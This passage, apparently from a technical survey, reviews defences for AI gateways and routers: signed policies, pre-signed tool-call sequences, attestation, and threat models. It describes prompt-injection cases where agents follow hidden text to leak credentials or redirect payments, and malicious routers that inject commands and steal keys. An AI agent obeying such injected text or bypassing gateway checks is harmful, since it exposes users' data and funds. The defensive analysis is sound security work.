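Here $M_u$ contains the fields that the user can see, $M_m$ the inputs meant for the model, and $\tau$ a timestamp. The service puts $M$ in canonical form, computes its digest $h_M = H(M)$ and evaluates $k$ yes-or-no rules:

$$C(M) = \bigwedge_{j=1}^{k} r_j(M).$$

If any rule fails, $C(M)$ is 0 and the service rejects the call. If all pass, a hardware security module (a device that signs without releasing its key) signs $h_M$. A second routine verifies the signature, adds the manifest to a transparency log and accepts the call. A third routine runs the tool and exports a digest of its output for auditors.

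A valid signature here means the service found the call compliant when it signed. The second routine doesn't evaluate the rules again, so it relies on the service to have evaluated them honestly. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that no attacker can extract the key from the module, but an attacker who controls the service doesn't need to extract it, because the module will sign whatever digest the service submits.

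They bound the probability of a successful attack by

$$P_{\text{attack}} \le 2^{-\lambda} + \frac{\epsilon}{T_{\text{epoch}}} + 2^{-\kappa}.$$

The first term covers forged signatures, and the last covers tampering with the log. With $\lambda = \kappa = 128$, each is about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so the middle term, which is meant to cover replay, makes up practically the whole bound. If $\epsilon$ is one second, a validity window $T_{\text{epoch}}$ of one minute gives 1.7%, and a window of one hour gives 0.03%. According to the formula, a longer window makes replay less likely.

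A longer window actually helps the attacker, because a captured manifest works every time until it expires unless the verifier stores nonces. An attacker who sends the copy at a random moment in the 24 hours after signing succeeds with probability $T_{\text{epoch}}/24\,\text{h}$, which is 0.07% for the one-minute window and 4.2% for the one-hour window. The middle term would make sense as the probability of a different event, in which a small clock error lets through a manifest that has just expired. An earlier draft of the paper concludes that the whole sum is negligible in $\lambda$, although the middle term does not contain $\lambda$.

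The routines as written have another gap, because the service checks the timestamp before signing but the second routine checks only the signature. If someone captured a signed manifest and submitted it directly to the second routine, the manifest would pass, perhaps even after it expired. Jamshidi and colleagues describe no nonce store that would prevent this.

The system was tested with three models (GPT 5.3, LLaMA-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3) and batches of 100 to 50,000 manifests, with a different kind of violation injected in each of four settings.

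| Setting | Injected violation | Rejected | Mean verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Copy of an expired manifest | 99.2% | 3.8 ms |
| Finance | Access beyond the permitted scope | 98.7% | 4.1 ms |
| Document retrieval | Changed tool name and metadata | 99.4% | 4.5 ms |
| Cooperating agents | Hidden or inconsistent metadata | 98.9% | 4.8 ms |

The healthcare test used an expired manifest, so it shows nothing about copies sent within the window.

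The paper does not explain the violations that got through (1.3% in the finance setting). They can't be forged signatures, because the chance of a forgery is $3 \times 10^{-39}$, far too small to produce one in 50,000 attempts. A yes-or-no rule about scope should also catch every violation it covers. Perhaps the rules missed some scopes, the policy actually allowed some of the injected requests, or the system let calls through when a check timed out. An insurer would need to know which, because an attacker could exploit a gap in the rules every time by repeating the same request, while a mislabelled test case is harmless. The 0.6% in the document-retrieval setting is even harder to explain, because the signature check was supposed to catch the altered manifests. The manifests may have been altered before they were signed.

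Jamshidi and colleagues also tested the system with one component switched off at a time. The full system wrongly accepted 0.8% of invalid requests. That rate rose to 18.7% without signing, 11.4% without the timestamp check, and 6.7% without canonical encoding. Removing the timestamp check also reduced replay detection from 99.1% to 22.8%. Differences this large suggest that each component contributes, whatever the cause of the remaining errors.

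The evidence on scale is weaker. The near-perfect linear fit ($R^2 = 0.998$) relates manifests processed to manifests submitted, and any system that doesn't lose requests would produce a nearly straight line. The fitted line even gives 50,520 processed manifests for 50,000 submitted. More worryingly, only about 80% of verifications succeeded at each batch size. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute much of this to delays between revoking a key and informing the verifiers. If many of the failures were legitimate calls, claims staff would notice quickly.

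Verification added less than 5% to running time. The abstract also gives 9.4 milliseconds on edge devices (small computers close to the user), but the body describes no experiment that produced this figure, and the settings table still has placeholders for the hardware and signature scheme.

### Callers that sign their own requests

In the design of Rajagopalan and Rao, every agent and every tool has its own key pair, and each receiver checks each message for itself. A caller that wants to use a tool sends

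$$(\textit{args}, \textit{policy}, \sigma), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(K, \textit{args} \,\|\, \textit{policy}),$$

where *policy* is the policy's identifier and $\|$ joins two texts. The full message also contains a session identifier and a sequence number that rises with each call.

The protocol has four phases. The agent or tool first registers and receives its keys. The caller then signs the invocation. The receiver's enforcement point verifies the signature, confirms that the policy identifier is the one the caller signed, and evaluates the policy. Finally, the tool signs its result, which also provides proof of the operation that a later rule can require. For example, the insurer could allow `send_email` only after a signed statement that a masking tool has processed the letter, so the gateway does not have to trust the assistant's account of what it has done.

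The receiver works out the applicable rules by combining policies from the company, the department, the team and the tool's owner. If a policy consists of allowed resources $R$, denied resources $D$ and constraints $C$, two policies combine to

$$(R_1 \cap R_2,\; D_1 \cup D_2,\; \text{the stricter of } C_1 \text{ and } C_2).$$

If the company allows 2,000 output tokens and the claims department allows 1,500, the limit is 1,500. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can only narrow what a caller may do.

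The proof assumes that the receiver has all the policies. An absent policy adds no constraints, so a receiver that treats a failed lookup as an absent policy would apply looser rules than the insurer wrote. The signature covers the policy's identifier, not its digest, so the design relies on a trusted policy store to keep the text for that identifier unchanged.

With sequence numbers instead of a nonce store, the receiver keeps only the highest number it has processed and rejects any message whose number is equal or lower. This takes almost no memory, but if two parallel calls arrive out of order, the receiver rejects the one that arrives second. The paper's proof that enforcement points are independent relies on the assumption that they share no run-time state. Two servers offering `lookup_claim` would then each keep their own highest number, so one could accept a message that the other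 had already processed, unless the signed text named its recipient.

Rajagopalan and Rao ran 174 test cases covering 11 attack patterns. The system blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate operation. They also imitated an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, in which a document contained hidden instructions for the agent to leak credentials. The agent's request to read the credentials file had a valid signature, but the enforcement point refused it because the policy denied any path containing "credential". Protecting a password in a file called `notes.txt` would have required another rule.

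The perfect score does not clearly beat the 98.7% that Jamshidi and colleagues report. Even if the 174 cases were independent, zero misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.7%, and they are not independent, because many repeat the same 18 variants in different software frameworks. In addition, Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose software the paper describes.

Signing takes about 102 microseconds, fetching a policy takes 5 to 300 microseconds depending on where it is stored, and combining three to five policies takes under 100 microseconds. The complete check takes less than 1 millisecond, while a model-based guardrail adds 150 to 500 milliseconds. An insurer that finds its gateway slow should therefore look at the guardrail before giving up signatures.

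### Agents that propose but cannot sign

If an agent holds a signing key, malicious text can induce it to sign a harmful request, which only the policy can then block. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) gives the agent no key. Instead, a staff member signs a sequence of permitted steps in advance. The agent can propose tool calls, but a deterministic program runs only those that fit the current step.

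For the insurer, a handler might sign a sequence that opens one claim, drafts a letter and emails it to the claimant's address on file. Each step $i$ has a template $T_i$ that names the tool, fixes some arguments and limits the others. Starting from the last of $k$ steps, the signing software builds a chain in which each block contains the digest of the next:

$$B_k = T_k \,\|\, 0^{\lambda}, \qquad B_i = T_i \,\|\, H(B_{i+1}), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk,\; H(B_1) \,\|\, k\big).$$

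The row of $\lambda$ zeros marks the end of the chain. One signature therefore fixes every template and their order. The first template only describes the task, and the rest authorise tool calls. When the sequence arrives, the controller verifies $\sigma$ once. Before each step, it hashes the next block and releases the template only if the result matches the expected digest. It runs the agent's proposed call only if the arguments satisfy that template. If the claim file contains the sentence "send this file to the following address", the agent may well propose that email, but the controller will not send it because the address does not match the template.

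How the controller compares arguments depends on the argument. Account numbers must match exactly, while recipients may be listed in any order. Invoice items may also be in any order, but each must appear the same number of times, so two identical charges don't match one.

Weng and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 69.4% of runs with DeepSeek-Chat and 44.4% with GPT-4o-mini. With the signed sequences, the rates fell to 0% and 8.3%. The attacks that still succeeded all came from a task in which the attacker only wanted the agent to mention a particular hotel, which involves no tool call for the controller to block.

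In a harder test of 85 cases, the attacker left the tool unchanged and altered only the payee or the amount. Without the defence, GPT-4o-mini used the attacker's arguments every time, and DeepSeek-Chat did so in 51.8% of cases. With the defence, none of these calls ran. GPT-5 Reasoning's undefended rate was only 9.4%, largely because it produced a usable tool call in just 12 cases, 8 of which followed the attacker.

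Comparing the request with the template blocks a wrong payee, while the signature shows that the template came from the handler and not from the agent or a poisoned document. Progent, a rival defence in which a model drafts the restrictions, also let no attack through on AgentDojo when the agent used Kimi 2.6. With weaker models, some of the drafted restrictions were too loose and attacks succeeded.

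The protection can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On 30 office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a workplace, the undefended agent fully completed five and the defended agent four. When the testers planted malicious files, the undefended agent completed one task and followed the attacker in six, while the defended agent again completed four and never followed the attacker. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended work such as research or coding, because nobody can sign the steps before knowing what they are.

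The signature covers the first digest and the number of blocks, but no nonce or date. If someone captured a complete signed sequence and submitted it as a new session, it would pass every check described above again. To prevent this for a sequence that makes a payment, the staff member would have to put a one-time reference into a template, and the controller would have to store the references already used.

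## Which attackers the check stops

The replayed request, the added tool and the altered payee all failed because the attacker controlled neither the gateway nor the signing key. Other attackers control one of these or reach a model without using the gateway.

### On the network and in the policy store

An attacker who intercepts the insurer's traffic must first get past TLS, which hides the content and reveals tampering. Signatures matter when TLS ends before the gateway, for example at a load balancer that decrypts traffic and passes it on. An attacker there can read the claim text, but an altered policy or request fails its signature check, and a replayed request fails the nonce check. This protection works only if the gateway has the authentic public keys and the request signature covers the message body.

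The attacker can still block messages, which keeps old rules in force until they expire and can then cause an outage. If version 8 of the manifest withdraws `model-b` but never arrives, the gateway applies version 7 until it expires on 31 December. After that, a gateway that fails closed refuses every request. A shorter validity period limits how long the old rules last but makes the outage start sooner. PayPal's gateway also keeps its last good revision when an update fails. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, its management interface distinguishes the saved revision from the one in force, so an administrator can notice that a change has not taken effect.

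A person who can edit the policy store can withhold updates but can't write new rules, as long as they can't use the signing key, even indirectly. At PayPal, a program automatically builds each policy bundle from a database. If that program also signed the bundles, anyone who could edit the database could get their own rules signed. The rules should therefore be signed when a person approves them, not when the program packages them.

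An attacker can also change the data that the rules depend on instead of the rules themselves. PayPal's model restrictions name organisational leaders, and the gateway looks up each caller's chain of managers in the staff directory. Someone who could edit the directory could place themselves under a leader whose staff may use a restricted model. If PayPal signed its policies, the signatures would still verify, because the policies would not have changed.

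### The calling application and the routes around the gateway

An application that goes through the gateway can't loosen a signed policy, add a tool or raise its own budget. But the policy doesn't force it to use the gateway. If a developer puts an API key into the claims assistant and connects directly to the provider, no rule in the manifest applies to the call, and the gateway has no record of it.

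Complete mediation, one of the conditions for Schneider's monitor, here means that no call can reach the model without passing through the enforcement point. To test for it, an organisation can map every connection through which an application's text could reach a model, then remove the gateway from the map. If any path remains, mediation is incomplete, and signing the policy doesn't close that path.

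PayPal built its gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and stops callers from bypassing it mainly by keeping providers' keys from them. The gateway's model registry contains only the names of secrets. The gateway obtains the credential for a call and never returns it to the caller. Depending on the provider and the caller, that credential may belong to the individual user, to the gateway itself, or for a short time to the calling application.

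Withholding keys works only if no other valid ones are in circulation. An organisation that puts a gateway in front of existing applications must revoke the keys those applications used and stop staff from creating new ones on the provider's website.

Storing all the keys in one place also gives callers a reason to attack the gateway. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway. Any authenticated user could redirect a provider call to an address of their choice, and the gateway would send its provider credentials there. LiteLLM checked requests against a list of forbidden parameters, but the list was incomplete and the check ignored nested parameters. The maintainers released fixes in August 2026. A list of permitted parameters, applied at every level of nesting, would also have blocked dangerous parameters that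 nobody had anticipated.

Outbound network rules block direct calls to model providers even when an application has a key. The insurer's firewall can let only the gateway connect to providers, and let application servers connect only to the gateway and the few other systems they need. An application's key then doesn't work from those servers, though a thief could still use it from elsewhere. These rules are harder to write when a provider shares network addresses with other services. PayPal, for example, reaches Gemini and Claude through a Google cloud platform, and a company that blocked such a platform by address might also cut off storage its applications need.

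Sasidharan and colleagues describe no outbound rules. They report that governed AI traffic now flows through one entry point, but governed traffic is by definition the traffic that the gateway handles, so this doesn't show that all AI traffic goes through it. Their account of credentials supports the narrower claim that the gateway's clients can use the company's provider accounts only through the gateway. The paper gives no figures for calls that bypass the gateway, and these calls would not appear in the gateway's own records.

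The gateway treats a thief who has a caller's credential as that caller, so the thief doesn't need to bypass it. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen one works. At PayPal, a service issues signed tokens to internal platforms that act for a signed-in user. Each token names the user and the platform, and expires no later than the proof of sign-in that the platform presented. The platform can't choose which user the token names. It can add labels to help allocate costs, but these never grant access.

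Credentials can leak through ordinary logging. In an incident report from March 2026, LiteLLM said that a custom guardrail could cause the gateway to copy callers' authorisation headers, including keys, into its spending logs. Anyone with access to those logs could reuse a long-lived key, but a one-hour token would probably have expired.

A request can also pass through the gateway and miss a check. PayPal's control service has to approve each text request before Envoy's other filters handle it. Voice calls take another route, where Envoy forwards audio as it arrives, without buffering. A filter that has to read a whole message before releasing it could not run there. For text, an application turns on data masking through its configuration and a flag in the request. Sasidharan and colleagues do not say what happens if an application omits a flag it should set.

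The budget may have a similar gap. The control service records a call's cost when the response ends. PayPal's earlier usage log missed some calls whose client disconnected before the response ended, so the company moved the log into Envoy, which also records interrupted calls. The paper doesn't specify whether interrupted calls also count towards the budget. If they don't, a caller could read nearly all of each answer, disconnect, and never reach the cap.

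Employees can bypass the gateway however well it works. An employee can photograph a claim and upload it to a personal chatbot account over a mobile connection, where the insurer's firewall has no effect. A developer can run an open-weight model on a laptop without sending calls off the machine or needing a provider's key. The insurer could use a separate control to restrict what staff install on company laptops.

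Tools that call models are harder to notice because the call that starts them is legitimate. A vendor might run the server behind `lookup_claim` and send each claim file to a model under its own account. The insurer's manifest permits the tool but has no effect on that second call. PayPal governs tools through a separate hub and is still working to bring tool calls and autonomous agents under the same entry point as model calls. Even a shared entry point would not cover calls from a vendor's servers, so the insurer would have to address those in its contract with the vendor.

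### An agent misled by injected text

An honest application can behave like a hostile one if its agent reads a document containing malicious instructions and follows them. Traefik's *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026) argues that controls inside the agent's own process are unreliable in that case, because whatever compromises the process can disable them too. Traefik sells gateways, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is consistent with Schneider's requirement that a program be unable to tamper with its monitor.

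A signed policy checked outside the agent keeps a misled agent to the permitted models and within the budget. It limits the agent to the permitted tools only if every tool call goes through an enforcement point. The claims assistant runs its own tools, so the insurer would also need a check at each tool's server.

Within those limits, the agent can become a confused deputy, a component with valid authority that someone without that authority can misuse. Suppose a claimant's letter contains hidden text asking for the other driver's home address. The agent is allowed to look up claims and draft letters, so it finds the address and includes it. The model, tool and token count all comply with the policy, and every signature is valid, so the check passes. Narrower rules can help. In the design of Weng and colleagues, for example, a staff member could fix the claim number and recipient in advance,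 but a free-text letter to the right recipient could still contain the address.

### The gateway's operator

A customer who sends a signed policy to a third-party router can later prove which rules the router received, if the router acknowledges them. The router's operator can't forge a different policy in the customer's name, but can still ignore the real one, copy the prompts and rewrite the answers.

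In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested how often operators abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free routers from public communities. According to Crosley, who draws on the full paper, the researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the effects of harmful commands. The agent's tasks involved running shell commands, installing software and changing files.

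The sandbox executed every returned tool call while the researchers monitored network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A separate analysis agent then classified suspicious cases as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious. The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it had replaced a tool call with a command or software package under an attacker's control. They also sent planted AWS credentials through the routers and watched for anyone using them.

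One paid router and eight free ones injected code. Two of the free ones tried to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only sessions that ran commands without user approval on Rust or Go projects. Seventeen free routers, about 4%, used a planted AWS credential, and one drained a planted Ethereum wallet containing less than $50.

These numbers are probably too low, because an operator can copy a prompt without leaving a trace the customer could see, and the tests may not have set off every trigger. But the sample comes largely from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study excludes enterprise gateways. It also can't show whether paid routers are safer. Even in a random sample, one case in 28 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

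An honest router operator may have a dishonest supplier, since routers often buy access from other routers and the customer configures only the first. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an altered tool call could have run immediately.

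A customer can inspect the tool calls that come back, and Liu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on synthetic data. The most effective was a policy gate on the customer's machine, which blocked shell commands that fetched files from unlisted domains or installed unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 attack samples and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands. But the gate failed every time the attacker put the malicious file on a permitted domain or had a harmless-looking command run a script already on the machine. Signing the gate's list would not have stopped these attacks, because the list allowed them.

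Anomaly screening, which scores how suspicious each tool call looks, flagged 89% of plain injections and about half of the disguised ones, but also 6.7% of harmless calls. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of those that swapped one software package for another. The third defence, a log of requests and responses, blocked nothing but could help a customer find out later which sessions had used a bad router.

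Liu and colleagues conclude that no client-side control can prove that a router preserved the provider's response. Xie and colleagues, summarising that study, note that checks on the response also cannot protect secrets in the request, because the router reads them before the response arrives. They propose running the router's relay code in an enclave that the customer can verify.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* examines what coding agents do with an altered response. The experiment ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode through a router that inserted 400 hand-written malicious tool calls at four levels of subtlety. The crudest level replaced the provider's whole response. The second added a malicious call to the response, and the third also rewrote the explanation to match that call. At the subtlest level, a model generated a new response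 token by token, combining the probabilities from an honest context with those from a context that included the attack.

Without extra defences, no agent resisted the attacks at any level. A list of permitted commands and a review by another model helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented them. The experiment measures the harm a hostile router could do, not how many routers are hostile. The provider's model may have answered correctly in this attack, so training it to resist injected instructions would not help.

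### Compromised gateway software

An honest operator can unknowingly run malicious code, as two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 showed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the first. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. The versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. The maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build process, and PyPI (2026) also attributes it to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which a build tool installs an attacker's package in place of the intended one, but the maintainers' account does not support this.

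The malicious code was in the gateway's server file. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, which often contain provider keys, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. A firewall that allowed the gateway to connect only to its model providers would have blocked that transfer. Users of the official container image were unaffected because the image fixed the versions of its dependencies.

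The maintainers then began signing their container images. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, they also restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. But on 21 October, LiteLLM's release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the maintainers' analysis. In May, a configuration file containing a master key for one of the project's experimental systems ended up in a public code repository. The team noticed the mistake and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to obtain an access token belonging to the owner of the project's GitHub organisation, and later obtained two engineers' tokens. Earlier in the week of the malicious release, the team had relaxed its publishing rule so that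 any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the malicious release and another to approve it.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious package was on PyPI for less than two hours, while container tags such as "latest" pointed to the malicious build for about two and a half. The security company Wiz cited an estimate of 49,000 downloads and found that the malware queried the gateway's database table of stored provider credentials.

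A signed usage policy would not have stopped either attack. Malicious code inside the gateway can steal keys and prompts while applying every rule correctly, or it can skip the rules. The signature on the October container images did not help either, because it correctly showed that they came from LiteLLM's pipeline. Users who had pinned an older version avoided the malware.

### The provider and the policy's author

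A correctly working gateway sends the provider only requests that comply with the policy. This limits what the provider learns, for instance when a filter masks bank details. But once a request arrives, the policy can't stop the provider from keeping the data, processing it outside the EU or running a different model from the one requested. The insurer has to rely on its contract here, though the gateway can still reject a forbidden tool call in the provider's answer.

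The policy's author can write and sign a harmful rule, and every gateway will accept it. The signature links the rule to the author's key, which helps an investigator as long as nobody has stolen that key. A second reviewer can catch the rule earlier. PayPal requires such a review for some spending caps and can tie the approval to the exact changes the reviewer saw, so the system detects later edits. However, Sasidharan and colleagues describe this approval only for changes from business units. They mention no second approver for platform administrators, whose mistakes or malicious changes could do more damage because they set rules for the whole company.

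### When one team controls everything

A sceptic could argue that ordinary access control on a file already does what a signature does. The argument has four premises:

1. The security team writes the policy and can use the signing key.
2. The same team runs the gateway, so it can change the public key in the configuration or turn off the signature check.
3. File permissions prevent everyone else from changing the policy.
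4. A signature stops only people who can change the policy but can neither get it signed nor alter the gateway.

If the first three premises are true, no attacker fits the description in the fourth, so signing stops no one. The team still has to protect a signing key and renew the policy before it expires, and a missed renewal could shut down the service.

To see when the argument fails, let $W$ be everyone who can change the policy somewhere between its author and the gateway, $K$ everyone who can get a policy signed, and $G$ everyone who can alter the gateway's configuration or software. The people a signature can stop are

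$$W \setminus (K \cup G).$$

If an insurer has one gateway and three engineers who administer everything, checking the policy's signature doesn't stop any of those engineers. It also doesn't stop an intruder who takes over one of their accounts, because the intruder gains the same powers.

Separation of duties can put people in this set. Suppose department managers draft spending limits, a compliance officer signs them and a platform team runs the gateway. A manager who changes a limit after approval is in $W$ but not in $K$ or $G$, so the gateway rejects the change. Moving the key to the compliance officer doesn't take the platform team out of $G$, so that team can still disable the check, although the insurer could require two people to approve any change to the gateway's configuration.

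The sceptic's third premise also becomes doubtful when an organisation has many gateways. If the insurer runs twenty in several countries, each policy may pass through a central server, regional copies and backups, all with their own administrators. File permissions would have to be correct on every one of those systems. With signatures, an administrator of a regional copy can't change the rules unnoticed, so the insurer can concentrate on protecting one key and the twenty gateways. This only works if the insurer delivers the gateways' configuration separately from the policies. If one deployment tool installs both the policy and the public key, whoever controls that tool belongs to $G$.

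Separation of duties failed in LiteLLM's October release. The rule required two engineers, but the pipeline could check only that two accounts had acted, and one attacker held the tokens for both. Separation of duties is useful only if a single intrusion can't collect all the credentials and the person who approves a policy reads it.

A small insurer with one team and one gateway would do better to start by revoking unused provider keys and blocking direct connections to providers, because those measures restrict applications that try to bypass the gateway and a signature can't. Signing becomes worthwhile once people outside the team can edit the policy or handle copies of it.

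| Attacker | What the signed policy guarantees | Main assumption | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network | The gateway rejects altered policies | The gateway has the authentic public key | Blocking updates or requests |
| Someone who can edit the policy store | The gateway rejects new or older rules | The signing key is out of reach and the gateway checks versions | Withholding updates, or changing data the rules depend on |
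| Calling application | Its calls comply with the enforceable rules | Complete mediation | Personal accounts, local models, and tools that call models |
| Agent misled by injected text | It stays within its permitted models, tools and budget | Every model and tool call passes an enforcement point | Misuse of permitted tools and data |
| Gateway's operator | The operator can't forge rules in the author's name | The operator can't use the author's key | Ignoring the rules, copying prompts, altering answers |
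| Compromised gateway software | No protection for calls through that gateway | None | Stealing keys and prompts, or skipping checks |
| Provider | It receives only requests that comply with the policy | The gateway works correctly and its filters find sensitive data | Keeping data, or running a different model |
| Policy's author | Others can trace the rules to the author's key | Nobody has stolen the key | Signing harmful or mistaken rules |

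## Proving that the gateway ran the check

A router's operator can promise customers that the gateway verifies every policy and enforces every rule, but a dishonest operator could sign the same promise, so it isn't evidence. Publishing the gateway's source code isn't enough either, since the operator could run a different program. An auditor who distrusts an insurer's own gateway team has the same problem. Customers and auditors both need evidence about the running program from someone other than its operator. Remote attestation provides that evidence through the maker of the hardware.

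### From a loaded program to a verified connection

An enclave blocks the machine's owner from accessing the code and memory inside it, but a remote customer still can't tell what code that is. Remote attestation gives the customer a hardware-signed statement of what code is running. Suppose the insurer's claims assistant connects to a third-party router that uses an enclave.

1. Load. The operator loads a program image into the enclave.
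2. Measure. The platform hashes the exact image. The resulting digest is the measurement $m$, and changing a single instruction changes it.
3. Challenge. The assistant sends a fresh nonce $n$, so that the operator can't answer with a statement recorded before swapping the program.
4. Quote. The enclave creates a key for its TLS connections and a certificate containing the public half. The platform then issues a quote, a document whose signature traces back to the hardware's maker and which contains $m$, $n$ and a digest of the certificate.
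5. Verify. The assistant checks the signature and confirms that the enclave isn't in debug mode, which would let the operator inspect it. It then compares the quote's contents with the measurement it expects, the nonce it sent and the certificate on its own connection.
6. Send. The assistant releases the prompt only if every check passes.

If $m^*$ is the expected measurement and $pk_{\text{root}}$ the maker's public key, the assistant accepts a quote $\rho$ when

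$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk_{\text{root}}, \rho) \;\wedge\; m_\rho = m^* \;\wedge\; n_\rho = n \;\wedge\; h_\rho = H(\text{cert}).$$

Without the last comparison, an operator could run the correct program on one machine, fetch a genuine quote from it, and receive the customer's traffic on another.

The expected measurement $m^*$ should come from a reproducible build, a process that turns the same source code into the same bytes on any computer. The insurer, or a reviewer it trusts, reads the source, builds the image and hashes it. Otherwise, the insurer has to trust the operator's value for $m^*$. Reading the source is as important as building the image, because a program with a back door also has a valid measurement.

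Tying the quote to the connection has proved difficult. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing it. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected products include Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. The attack is possible because the protocol checks the server's software but not its location, so a customer who expects a server in a particular data centre needs separate evidence that it is there.

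### Where to put the policy

The measurement identifies the program, but the insurer also wants to know which rules the program applies. The operator can build the policy manifest into the image, so that a single comparison of the measurement confirms both the program and the policy.

The drawback is that every policy change produces a new measurement. If version 8 of the manifest only raises the daily budget, the operator still has to build and publish a new image, and every client has to approve the new measurement before connecting. Withdrawing a rule is harder, because the operator can keep running the old image. If version 8 instead removes `model-b`, clients will accept the old image until someone tells them to reject its measurement.

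Alternatively, the image can contain only the policy engine and the security team's public key. When the enclave starts, it loads the manifest, verifies the signature, and adds the policy's digest $d_P$ to the quote, along with the nonce and the certificate's digest. Changing the policy then doesn't change the measurement. Clients need only the new digest, which the insurer can give them directly because it wrote the policy.

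This arrangement relies more on the source review, which has to establish that the program applies the same policy whose digest it reports. It also requires clients to compare $d_P$ every time. An enclave that keeps no records loses track of the highest version it has accepted whenever it restarts, so the operator could restart it with version 7, and a client that checked only the measurement would not detect the change. A quote also doesn't cover a policy loaded after it was made, so the enclave should close existing connections when the policy changes.

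Provider addresses change rarely enough to go in the image. Budgets and model lists are better suited to a separate digest.

### AEGIS, a router that can't read its traffic

Xie and colleagues built their proposed router, AEGIS, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon service that isolates a virtual machine from its host. The enclave terminates the client's TLS connection, relays requests and responses, and holds the list of permitted provider addresses. Authentication, account selection, stored credentials, billing and management stay on the host, which the design treats as hostile.

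The host and the enclave communicate through two calls with 18 fields in total. In the first, the enclave forwards the caller's credential, and the host returns a provider name, an endpoint policy name and a provider credential. The enclave looks up the network address in its own list. The prototype has three valid combinations, so the host's choice conveys at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits per request. In the second call, the enclave reports token counts and other usage figures. None of the fields can carry prompt text or a network address.

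A small proxy on the customer's machine verifies the enclave before releasing the prompt and the gateway credential. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier attested gateways let clients verify only after sending the prompt, which is too late to keep it secret.

The security definitions describe games that a malicious host tries to win. For confidentiality, the host chooses two request bodies $b_0$ and $b_1$ that produce the same observable sizes, timing and usage. The client sends $b_\beta$ for a random bit $\beta$, and the host makes a guess $\beta'$. The design is confidential if

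$$\left|\Pr[\beta' = \beta] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

is negligible, meaning that the host does practically no better than tossing a coin. Three more definitions require a negligible probability of each of these events:

- The plaintext request reaches an address outside the approved list.
- The provider receives a body $b' \neq b$, or the client accepts a response $r' \neq r$.
- The client accepts a truncated stream as a complete answer.

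The host can still make any request fail. For confidentiality, Xie and colleagues prove

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\text{conf}} \le \mathrm{Adv}^{\text{memory}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\text{execution}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\text{quote}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\text{client}} + \mathrm{Adv}^{\text{provider}}.$$

The terms on the right measure an attacker's chances of reading enclave memory, making the program deviate from its code, forging a quote, and breaking the encrypted connection on either side of the enclave. The proof also assumes that the relay program leaks nothing through its logs, error messages or headers. The researchers support that assumption with tests and leave a machine-checked proof for later.

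They also modelled the protocol in ProVerif, a tool that searches protocol designs for attacks, and removed one check at a time. Without the nonce, ProVerif could no longer prove that verification was fresh or that each request was accepted only once. Without the connection key in the quote, it could not prove any of the five properties, including secrecy of the prompt.

The practical tests covered the four router attacks from Liu and colleagues' study: rewriting a tool call, substituting a lookalike package, attacking only after a trigger, and scanning for secrets. All four succeeded on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. These tests confirm that the implementation keeps plaintext from the host, which all four attacks need. AEGIS doesn't try to detect attacks, so the tests don't measure detection.

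The operator still learns the gateway credential, the provider, the token counts, and the size and timing of each encrypted piece. Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of streamed responses and note that a router operator is especially well placed to do so. The prototype does not pad the pieces to hide their sizes.

The protected path adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The same relay running as an ordinary program adds 3.7, so the enclave and the client's proxy account for the other 2. The protected path adds 52 milliseconds to a 1-megabyte request and 183 to a 4-megabyte request, because every byte must cross the boundary encrypted. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. These measurements used a local substitute for the provider. In tests with three real providers, all 100 requests to each succeeded, with median response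 times of roughly one second.

### How much code a customer has to trust

The AEGIS relay has 851 lines of code, short enough for a customer to read. To test whether coding agents could audit it, Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws, one at a time. Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight, missing a mismatch between a destination's host and path and a flaw that let the host control the model named in the request. Neither agent reported any flaws in the clean version.

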